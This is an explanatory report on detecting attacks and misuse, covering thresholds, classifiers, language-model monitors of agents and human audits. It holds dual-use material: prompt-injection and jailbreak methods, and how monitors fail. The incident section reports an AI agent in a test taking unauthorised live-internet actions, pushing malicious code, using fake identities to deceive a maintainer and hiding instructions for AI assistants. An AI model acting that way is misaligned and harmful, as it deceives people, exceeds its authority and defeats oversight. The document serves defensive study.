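Robust statistics, such as the median, limit the influence of extreme data points. If an attacker can alter the totals on 10% of the service's days, the median daily total rises by at most about 14 requests, however large the altered totals are, while the mean can rise without limit. The median doesn't provide this protection if the attacker affects every day. For normally distributed data, it also needs about 57% more data than the mean to be equally precise.

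The operator can also keep an old baseline for comparison. A rise from 10,000 to 13,000 would then be obvious, but someone would still have to find out whether new customers or an attacker caused it.

### Secret, random and optimised thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret causes no extra false alarms, and an attacker who is unsure where it is may leave a safety margin. Kloft and Laskov advise against relying on secrecy, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows how it works. An attacker who can observe the same traffic as the detector can build roughly the same baseline. Conventional choices such as three standard deviations are also easy to guess, and anyone whose account gets blocked learns something about where the threshold is. A rule that thousands of banks must apply cannot be kept secret.

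If the operator instead picks the threshold at random each day, the attacker cannot know it in advance. Suppose the 5,000-account service uses 10,200 on 5.8% of days and 10,400 on the rest. Its false-alarm rate is 0.135%, the same as with a fixed threshold of 10,300. Using each threshold half the time would raise the number of false alarms from about 0.5 a year to about four, because the lower threshold causes nearly all of them.

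| | Fixed threshold | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total that never sets off the alarm | 10,300 | 10,200 |
| Chance of an alarm when the total is 10,400 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Chance of an alarm on a day with 50 extra requests | 0.62% | 0.41% |

With a random threshold, a cautious attacker who can control the exact total has to send 100 fewer requests a day. But a bolder attacker can now bring the total to 10,400 and go an average of 17 days before an alarm. The random threshold also makes it harder to detect a simple attacker who adds 50 requests a day without knowing the total.

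Whether randomising is worthwhile therefore depends on what the attacker stands to lose. Game theory addresses this by assuming that the attacker will respond to whatever the operator chooses. Going from 10,200 to 10,400 requests a day gains the attacker 200, at a 5.8% risk of an alarm. That is worth the risk unless an alarm would be worse for the attacker than losing about 3,450 requests. Losing a free account would probably not deter anyone, but the prison sentence for structuring might.

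The same reasoning can help to choose a fixed threshold. In the water tank example, suppose a false alarm costs the operator $1,000 and each unit of error costs an average of $10, after allowing for the chance that there is no attacker. If the test without memory has its threshold at t, an attacker will keep the residual at t, so the expected cost per step is:

cost = 1,000 × P(noise > t) + 10t

The cost is lowest when the threshold t is about 2.7. If each unit of error costs $100 instead, the best threshold is about 1.7, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.3% to 4.8% per step.

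These results depend on guesses about what the attacker wants and how serious the damage would be. Some attackers may want false alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that send so much junk data that the operator turns the detector off, and a lower threshold makes this easier.

None of these methods helps against attacks that leave the statistic unchanged, such as the takeover of 100 accounts and false data injection. The attacker doesn't need to know where the threshold is, so keeping it secret or picking it at random makes no difference. No threshold reduces the harm from these attacks, so a game-theoretic calculation would only minimise false alarms, which the operator could do by switching the alarm off.

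## What reading the content adds

An alarm on the daily total cannot catch someone who sends 200 requests that the software classifies as harmless but that return other customers' records. Anyone who opened one of the responses would see that the records don't belong to the account that requested them. Content inspection can catch attacks that a count misses because it uses information that the count discards.

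Reading the content can also make a small attack stand out. The attacker who adds 50 suspicious requests a day to the 10,000 innocent ones on the 5,000-account service raises the total by only half a standard deviation. Suppose a program reads every request and flags 80% of the attacker's and 0.1% of the innocent ones. On an ordinary day it flags about 10 requests, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The attack adds 40 flags, or nearly 13 standard deviations.

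More generally, suppose there are n innocent events and m harmful ones, all independent, and the program flags a share f of the innocent events and a share d of the harmful ones. The attack's footprint, in standard deviations, is m/√n in the total and dm/√(fn) in the number of flags. Inspection therefore multiplies the footprint by:

d / √f

In the example, the multiplier is about 25. But if the program flags the attack's harmful events no more often than innocent ones, d equals f and the multiplier is only 0.03. In that case, the total would be the better alarm. Nobody knows d in advance for a novel attack, and it depends heavily on the method the program uses to flag events.

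### Signatures

The simplest programs compare the text or bytes of each event with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. They return either the signature that matched or no match.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such checks for software built around language models. One danger for this software is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. A monitor can search prompts and retrieved documents for phrases typical of these attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier rules, and for markers that imitate the end of a document.

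A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described, and exact matching can miss even a known phrase if the spelling changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest also counting invisible characters and measuring how much a text changes when software converts it to standard characters. These checks detect signs of disguise, so they can work whatever the hidden words are.

Another approach is to describe legitimate content and flag everything else. If a tool should return only "true" or "false", a paragraph of instructions in its output is suspicious even if nobody has seen those instructions before. This works well for rigid formats but is of little use for emails and web pages, which can legitimately contain almost anything.

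### Trained classifiers

A classifier is trained on examples of harmful and harmless content. It gives each event a score, usually between 0 and 1. Unlike a signature, it can recognise new wording that resembles its training examples.

Anthropic uses this method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it would normally refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how it works:

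1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the one on chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category.
3. Software produces variants of these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
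4. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores the chatbot's reply as it appears and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

The researchers set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from step 3 to test the classifiers on new attacks. The guarded chatbot refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The trained classifiers also stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer real conversations and needed less computing power than three versions of a larger model that had only instructions or examples in its prompt.

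This is good evidence that a classifier can detect harmful requests disguised in new ways. It is much weaker evidence that a classifier can detect new kinds of harm, because every attempt used one of ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution. Developers can add another danger to the constitution and retrain the classifier without waiting for real examples, but they have to think of the danger first.

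Pramod and colleagues tested two ready-made classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on an attack outside their categories. When users split a harmful request into parts, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90. These fell to 0.80 and 0.63 when an AI system followed an instruction that someone had planted in its data. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with a list written for the test did not change how well it detected planted instructions, because no category described an AI system obeying an order its user never gave.

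### Language models as monitors

A general-purpose language model can act as a monitor without any special training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), describes such a judge as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the material to judge. C is the context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. The result R can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written explanation, which is useful because a person can check it.

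The operator of such a monitor doesn't need an example of every attack, because a broad question such as "Is this action harmful?" covers attacks that nobody has described. The model's answer may still be wrong. Al Masoud and colleagues report that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the candidates, and that attackers can manipulate it.

These monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, in its default mode, used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never produced a score, so the software recorded the lowest one. The AUROC was 0.500, the same as guessing, compared with 0.967 after the researchers turned the reasoning off. An operator would have seen what looked like a long quiet period. The researchers recommend counting how many different scores a monitor gives, a number that had dropped from 303 to 10 in this case.

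### Judging the conversation or the action

The main experiment by Pramod and colleagues, who work at Oxford, shows how much depends on the question a monitor has to answer. They built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to send emails, run commands and so on. It covers two kinds of misuse:

- In a split request, the user divides a harmful goal into steps that look harmless one at a time.
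- In an attack with a planted instruction, the agent comes across an order in a tool result, such as an email, and carries it out as if the user had given it.

The benchmark has 1,164 harmful transcripts with split requests and 583 harmless ones for comparison. Half of the harmful transcripts also include unrelated harmless requests. Another 2,828 transcripts contain a planted instruction, which the agent follows in 1,881 and ignores in 947. The remaining 1,644 are copies of harmful transcripts that end with the agent refusing.

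The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Three used ready-made classifiers, and the other 14 used language models, with different instructions, to score how suspicious each step was. The table shows four of these, all run on Google's Gemma 4 model. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor judges | Split requests: AUROC | Split requests: caught | Planted instructions: AUROC | Planted instructions: caught |
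|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from one message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| The purpose of all the tasks, from the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, from the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

All four methods inspect content. The two that judge from the whole conversation differ mainly in the question they answer, yet on planted instructions one was almost perfect and the other was close to chance.

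Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless transcripts in which the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged the conversation reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it, and gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score. Those flags might be useful to an operator who wants to hear about every attempted attack, but they would be almost no help in finding out whether the agent obeyed.

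The same gap appeared with all nine models that ran both monitors on planted instructions. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.71 when judging the conversation and between 0.81 and 0.99 when judging the action. Small models were worse at judging the action. In one family, the AUROC rose from 0.81 with 2 billion parameters to 0.98 with 27 billion.

The monitor needed to see earlier messages to catch split requests. It caught 78% of the harmful transcripts when it read one message at a time, compared with about 95% when it read the whole conversation. The 78% may be too high, because the detection figures leave out 105 harmful transcripts in which no single action was clearly harmful, and a monitor reading single messages would find those hardest to catch.

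The benchmark is also artificial. Gemma wrote the agents' replies and the tool results, though the other models' scores suggest that the pattern does not depend on Gemma monitoring text it wrote. The transcripts were fixed in advance, so these figures do not show how well the monitors would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

### When the flag comes

A monitor that raises an alarm after the agent has emailed stolen data to the attacker is too late to prevent the theft. Pramod and colleagues therefore also recorded when each monitor first raised a flag, and counted that flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completed the attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14, commits to sending it to a company's employees at message 25, and sends the stolen data at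 message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 therefore counts as well timed.

On split requests, all the monitors did badly by this measure. The best one, which judged quotations, caught 93% of the harmful transcripts, but its first flag was well timed in only 49.5%. That figure is also inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure false positives. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate transcripts, the first flag was well timed in 37.8% of the harmful transcripts, too early in 52.0% and too late in 1.9%, and the other 8.3% got no flag.

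Flags were much better timed on planted instructions, which the agent usually obeys soon after reading. The monitor that judged the agent's current action from the whole conversation gave a well-timed first flag in 94.9% of transcripts.

Most of the 21 early flags the researchers examined would have stopped a real attack sooner. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the fake email, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had nothing to do with any harm. The figures for split requests therefore understate how well the monitors prevent harm.

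But a flag on preparation may also interrupt a conversation that would have ended harmlessly. One set of the copies that end in a refusal tests this by having the agent refuse where it first did something harmful in the original. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. On nine models, the monitor that judged the conversation flagged 82% to 99%. It often gave the refusal a high score, apparently because the refusal mentioned the harm. These flags are understandable, since the users had asked for something harmful, but they use up attention on cases where the agent had already done the right thing.

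The exact timing figures are uncertain because language models, not people, labelled where harm began in the split requests. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, their labels pointed to the same message in 67.5% of them.

### Constitutional classifiers on real traffic

An early prototype of the constitutional classifiers was too strict to be practical. According to Sharma and colleagues, it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

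The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. It applies to classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The increase in refusals was also more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a low average can hide a larger burden on chemists and students.

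A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older design with three successors. The researchers paid people to look for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much computation each design uses relative to the older one.

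| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for anything suspicious | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier for anything suspicious | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

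Reading the prompt and the reply together helps because a reply that looks innocent alone can look clearly harmful next to the question it answers. The final design needs little computation because its probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while it writes. In a worked example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Only about 5.5% of traffic went on to the more computationally intensive classifier.

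The savings are large enough to be convincing. The evidence for better protection is weaker because people found few weaknesses in any of the designs. If the oldest and newest designs were equally strong and attempts were independent, a difference at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

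The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025. The classifiers ran in "shadow" mode, scoring queries without blocking them. A rate of 0.05% is about 500 flags per million queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, and the rate does not measure how many harmful queries the classifiers missed. All of these results come from Anthropic's own researchers.

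### Every score still needs a threshold

A classifier or language-model monitor outputs a score, so the operator still has to choose a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

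A monitor that scores each request separately has an advantage over a threshold on the total, because harmless requests, however many there are, do not dilute the score of a harmful one.

However, at the 10% false-positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allow, a million harmless transcripts would produce 100,000 flags that someone has to deal with.

The operator also cannot always choose a lower false-alarm rate. Many of the Oxford monitors gave their top score to a sizeable share of harmless transcripts, and no threshold can separate those from harmful transcripts with the same score. Of the six main results for Gemma, one had no usable threshold at a 10% limit, and five had none at a 2% limit.

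### Harm spread over many events

Reading events one at a time also discards information about how they relate to each other. A monitor that reads the whole conversation recovers some of it, which is why it does better on split requests. But a user could spread the parts of a request over several conversations or accounts. The Oxford benchmark doesn't test this, because each monitor sees only one transcript at a time. Pramod and colleagues suggest studying this next.

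The same problem arises without AI agents. Tavakkoli and colleagues simulated attacks on a city-government service. Reading any one client's requests would not reveal these attacks, but counting the different pages requested across all clients gives evidence of them.

### The cost of reading everything

Inspecting content takes far more computation than keeping a running total, especially when a language model does it. At four bytes per token, a language model would have to read a billion tokens a second to keep up with the 4 gigabytes of flow logs a second that Bridges and colleagues mention.

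Monitors that need context require even more computation. If a conversation has 72 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 7,200 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation at every new message processes 262,800. Storing intermediate results can reduce this computation, but monitoring the whole conversation still takes more than monitoring each message separately.

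More computation doesn't necessarily improve detection. Pramod and colleagues compared four sets of instructions with versions that told the monitor to reason step by step. On Gemma, reasoning multiplied the amount of text the monitor wrote by 49 to 80 for the three sets where they measured it. It raised the AUROC on split requests by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, reasoning multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUROC in all four cases. Asking the monitor about the agent's action instead of the conversation took much less computation and helped far more with planted instructions.

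### Encryption and privacy

A monitor in the middle of the network can count the bytes sent over an encrypted connection, but it cannot read them, so it cannot distinguish a routine backup from a stolen folder. To inspect the content, the operator has to put the monitor on a machine at either end of the connection or decrypt the traffic on the way. Decrypting it on the way creates a new place where an intruder could read it.

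AI service providers usually have easier access because the model has to process the user's text in readable form, but that doesn't settle whether they should inspect all of it. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that their AUROCs are not evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic. False positives make the intrusion worse because they can expose an innocent person's conversation to a reviewer or cut it off.

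Developers can reduce their use of private data, but it is hard to avoid entirely. Sharma and colleagues got harmless training examples from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. But they still had to run the classifiers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations to find out how often real customers would be wrongly refused.

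## What human review and random audits add

Unlike an automated monitor, which applies the same test to every event, a human reviewer can think of new tests while investigating. A reviewer at the 5,000-account service who finds one of the 200 seemingly innocent requests that return other customers' records can look up what else the account has requested and ask the engineers whether the service should ever send such a response.

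People can also use information that isn't in any log. A routine backup and the theft of a folder may produce identical flow records, but a colleague may know that the employee whose computer sent the folder was on holiday that day.

None of this helps if the reviewer never sees the event, so a lot depends on how the operator chooses what people read.

### How events reach a reviewer

The simplest arrangement is for people to read whatever an alarm has flagged. This weeds out false alarms, but it cannot find an attack that set off no alarm, and it can lose some that did. If the alarm catches a share d of attacks, staff open a share r of those alarms, and they recognise a fraction q of the attacks they open, the detection rate of the whole process is:

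d × r × q

With values of 90%, 50% and 80%, the process catches only 36% of attacks.

Analysts can also search the records without waiting for an alarm, which security teams call threat hunting. For example, an analyst might look for accounts that received replies containing more than one customer's name. A search like this can uncover an attack that no monitor covers, and one discovery can lead to others. But analysts search where they expect to find something, so they learn little about the rest of the records when they find nothing.

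In a random audit, the operator picks events by chance, whether or not an alarm went off, and a person reads them. Selection does not depend on what anyone expects an attack to look like, and an attacker cannot avoid it by staying under a threshold. Because every event has a known chance of selection, the operator can also use the results to estimate the total amount of harm. The drawback is that reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless events.

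### How many events an audit needs

Suppose a share p of all events is harmful, and a reviewer recognises a fraction q of the harmful events they read. A randomly chosen event then leads to a discovery with probability pq, and to nothing with probability 1 − pq. If the reviews are independent, the probability that n of them find at least one harmful event is:

1 − (1 − pq)^n

For a 95% chance of a discovery, n has to be about 3/(pq). The table gives the number of reviews for different values of p, and the working time at one minute per review.

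| Share of events that is harmful | Reviews needed, q = 1 | Reviews needed, q = 0.5 | Working time, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 100,000 hours |

An audit works well against abuse that is frequent or lasts a long time. An attacker who adds 50 suspicious requests a day to the usual 10,000 accounts for about 0.5% of them. A reviewer who reads 20 random suspicious requests a day and recognises every harmful one will find the first after a mean of about 10 days. If the reviewer recognises only half of them (q = 0.5), the mean is about 21 days, which is still shorter than the 29 days for CUSUM and the 161 days for the fixed threshold. The reviewer also has a harmful request to show, which is much better evidence than a high total.

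Random audits are less effective when the harmful requests are spread among all requests instead of just the suspicious ones. Suppose the service handles two million requests a day, and 200 of them, or 1 in 10,000, return other customers' records. Staff who review 1,000 random requests a day, and recognise every harmful one, have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. By then the attacker has sent about 6,000 of them. If the attacker stops after one day, the chance that that day's audit finds any of the 200 is 9.5%. If a single request copies the whole customer database, the chance that it is among the 1,000 reviewed is 0.05%.

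An audit that finds no harmful events still puts an upper limit on how common they can be. After 30,000 reviews that find none, the operator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 event in 10,000 is harmful, provided reviewers recognise every harmful event they see. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 1 in 5,000, or 400 requests a day on this service.

### Looking harder where harm is likely

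The operator can reduce the number of reviews needed by sampling more heavily from groups in which harm seems likely. Suppose new accounts send 1% of the two million requests but 160 of the 200 harmful ones. If half of the reviews go to new accounts and half to the rest, about 750 reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request, compared with 30,000 for a purely random audit. Both figures assume that reviewers recognize every harmful request they see.

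If the operator has guessed wrong and all 200 harmful requests come from older accounts, the weighted audit needs about 59,000 reviews. That is twice as many as a purely random audit needs, but an audit of new accounts alone would never find the attack. Giving every event some chance of selection is therefore important for catching novel attacks.

Weighted sampling also complicates the estimate of total harm, because each harmful request found has to count for all the requests it represents. If staff read 400 of the 20,000 requests from new accounts, each harmful one they find stands for 50. If they read 400 of the other 1,980,000, each stands for 4,950, so finding one more by chance adds 4,950 to the estimate.

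### The slow logins that exposed XZ Utils

In March 2024 an engineer found a backdoor by investigating odd behavior that no alarm had reported. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that he had noticed problems on machines running a development version of Debian Linux. Logins through SSH, a standard program for connecting to another computer, were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors was reporting faults.

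A failed login that used to take 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. Freund traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression software package. The backdoor was in the official releases, though he first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. It replaced a function that SSH uses when checking login keys, and Freund thought this would probably let an attacker get in or run commands.

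Reading the public source code would not have revealed the whole attack. Most of the malicious code was disguised as compressed test files, and the line that activated it was in the release packages but not in the source repository. The backdoor also checked for some tools an investigator might use.

A change in login time prompted Freund to look, although nobody had set a threshold on it. An alarm for logins of more than one second would have missed the change. An alarm set at half a second would have caught it, but would also have gone off whenever logins were slow for an innocent reason, and someone would still have had to find the cause. Freund found it, though he says in his message that he is not a security researcher.

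The discovery also took some luck. The slowdown came from one time-consuming step in the backdoor's code, and a faster version might have gone unnoticed. Whoever was behind the backdoor had already tried to fix the memory errors in the next release. Freund notes that the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems. We can't tell from one success how often curious engineers find backdoors, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

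### An AI agent and an open-source maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into another open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that model developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most of them in a single line of activity by one agent.

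That agent submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says the margin in several cases was "narrow, resting on human vigilance".

A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) describes how Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposed change by chance while looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections. He posted a warning that it contained hidden malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, to say that the code was clean. According to AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it would look independent.

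Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him. How often a reviewer recognizes an attack therefore depends partly on what the attacker does after the reviewer becomes suspicious.

Reviewing malicious code can be dangerous too. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one recipient tested a suspicious script from the agent in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly controlled. The recipient then warned the maintainer. The article also credits an ordinary safeguard on GitHub, which hosts the project. GitHub holds back automated checks on code from first-time contributors until someone approves them.

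AISI learned of the attack from an automated alert after its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. The alert also did not show what the agent was doing. Staff discovered the malicious code when they read through the agent's activity.

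Relying on people to catch attacks becomes riskier as attempts become more frequent. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If reviewers stop 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40%.

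### Why people miss rare things

The audit formula treats q as constant, but people become worse at recognising something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%.

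Other experiments have found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not be the only cause of those two figures, since tumours and hidden weapons can be hard to see even when they are common. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in both professions, so training does not remove it.

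These experiments used images, so the numbers may not carry over to people reading logs or conversations. If they did, an audit would need many more reviews. For example, a reviewer might recognise 90% of harmful events in a training exercise where half of the events are harmful. If the miss rate quadruples in real work, q falls to 60%, and the number of reviews needed at 1 harmful event in 10,000 rises from about 33,000 to 50,000. The effect could be larger still, because harmful events at that rate are a hundred times rarer than the targets in the baggage experiment.

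Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention instead. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, slowing people down may not help much, because someone whose mind is wandering can look at an event for a long time without taking it in.

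The effect is hard to eliminate. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when people did short bursts of trials with many targets and then learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving different rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

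An operator can estimate how often reviewers recognise harmful events by secretly adding known examples to the audit. If reviewers recognise 60 of 100 planted events, q is about 0.6 for events of that kind, though it may be lower for a novel attack.

### Too many alarms

People who review flagged cases also have to deal with volume. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the quietest day brought 24,000 alerts. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 250 people eight hours. A team of ten could read 4% of them in that time.

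*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue as the state in which at least one measure of alert handling exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. Such measures include the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious.

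By this definition a team can suffer from alert fatigue even if nobody feels tired, though many analysts do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) summarises earlier research that links burnout to workload, poor support from managers and the number of false positives. But the security staff in one study, by Kokulu and colleagues, did not see false positives as a main problem. They complained more about differences in priorities, such as managers who cared about metrics while analysts wanted usable tools. Reducing false alarms may therefore improve morale less than one would expect from their number, though it would still give analysts more time for each real attack.

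It is less clear how many attacks analysts miss because of fatigue, or whether AI assistance reduces that number. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether better indications of an AI system's confidence help people sort alerts. But the paper leaves that experiment to future work. Its results come from simulation, so they do not show how people would respond.

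### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

One way to deal with the shortage of reviewers is to have language models read everything. They don't get bored, and an operator can run as many copies as the budget allows. After Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used Claude to help search a large collection of transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed all of them. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 years to do the same.

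The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others of similar or worse severity. That is a useful check, but four incidents are too few to measure the recognition rate well. A reviewer that recognised half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that recognised 80% would do so 41% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be more like each other than like other incidents that might be in the transcripts. Claude also could not find harm in transcripts that the first scan had left out. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts, people would have to check about 9,200 false positives.

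An AI reviewer may also lack the context to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. AISI plans to have a second model review each action before an agent carries it out. According to The Hacker News, AISI accepts that this will be difficult in cybersecurity tests, because the agent is supposed to attack something, so permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. The reviewing model would need to be told exactly which machines the agent may attack.

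Attackers can also target AI reviewers directly. The agent in AISI's test hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a GitHub bug report, where people looking at the page could not see them but software that read the underlying text could. A person and a model are useful together here because they are vulnerable to different tricks. The model can also help the person, as it did when fake comments had shaken Demir's confidence and a chatbot helped him keep it.

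A second AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of attacks will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they always fail on the same ones. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when a model reviews the same kind of model. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, and a reviewer that accepted this reasoning would have let the attack through.

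Random audits by people can reveal what AI reviewers miss, but the audit formula also limits what they can rule out. Suppose people read 3,000 random transcripts from the 9.2 million that a model has passed as harmless, would recognise any harmful one, and find none. They can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 is harmful, but that could still be 9,200 transcripts. They would have to read about 300,000, and still find no harm, to lower that limit to 92.

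## How the methods work together

Operators can run a threshold alarm, a content classifier and human review on the same events, but the number of attacks they catch depends on which method filters events for the others. Suppose a novel attack sets off the alarm on the daily total 3% of the time, the rate Tavakkoli and colleagues measured for one detector on unseen attacks. A classifier that inspects the attack's requests flags it 60% of the time, and a person who sees the case recognises it 50% of the time. The last two rates are made up.

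If the classifier checks only what the alarm passes on, and people review only what the classifier flags, the attack is found only when all three methods catch it, which happens 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9% of the time. If the classifier checks everything and people review what it flags, the rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the methods make mistakes independently, so that a reviewer is as likely to recognise the attacks the classifier flags as those it misses. The table also shows the lowest and highest rates possible without this assumption.

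| Arrangement | Independent mistakes | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then classifier, then person | 0.9% | 0% | 3% |
| Alarm, then person | 1.5% | 0% | 3% |
| Classifier, then person | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Alarm or classifier, then person | 30.6% | 10% | 50% |

Methods run in series can't catch more attacks than the weakest of them would alone, so any chain that starts with the alarm catches at most 3%. The classifier misses 40% of attacks and the reviewer misses 50%, so both catch at least 10%, even if they never miss the same attack. The classifier should therefore come first here, whether or not the methods' mistakes are independent.

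In the last row, the alarm and the classifier work in parallel, and either can send a case to a person. The alarm adds only 0.6 percentage points against this attack, but it needs few resources and can catch floods of requests that look harmless individually.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised. The classifier catches 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the disguised ones, and reviewers recognise 80% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but both methods now miss most of the disguised attacks.

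In series, the classifier and the reviewer catch 72% of plain attacks and 6% of disguised ones, an average of 39%. That is better than the 30% they would catch if their mistakes were independent, because the attacks that get past the classifier are mostly ones that reviewers would also have missed. However, an attacker who knows about the weakness will disguise every attack, which lowers the detection rate to 6%.

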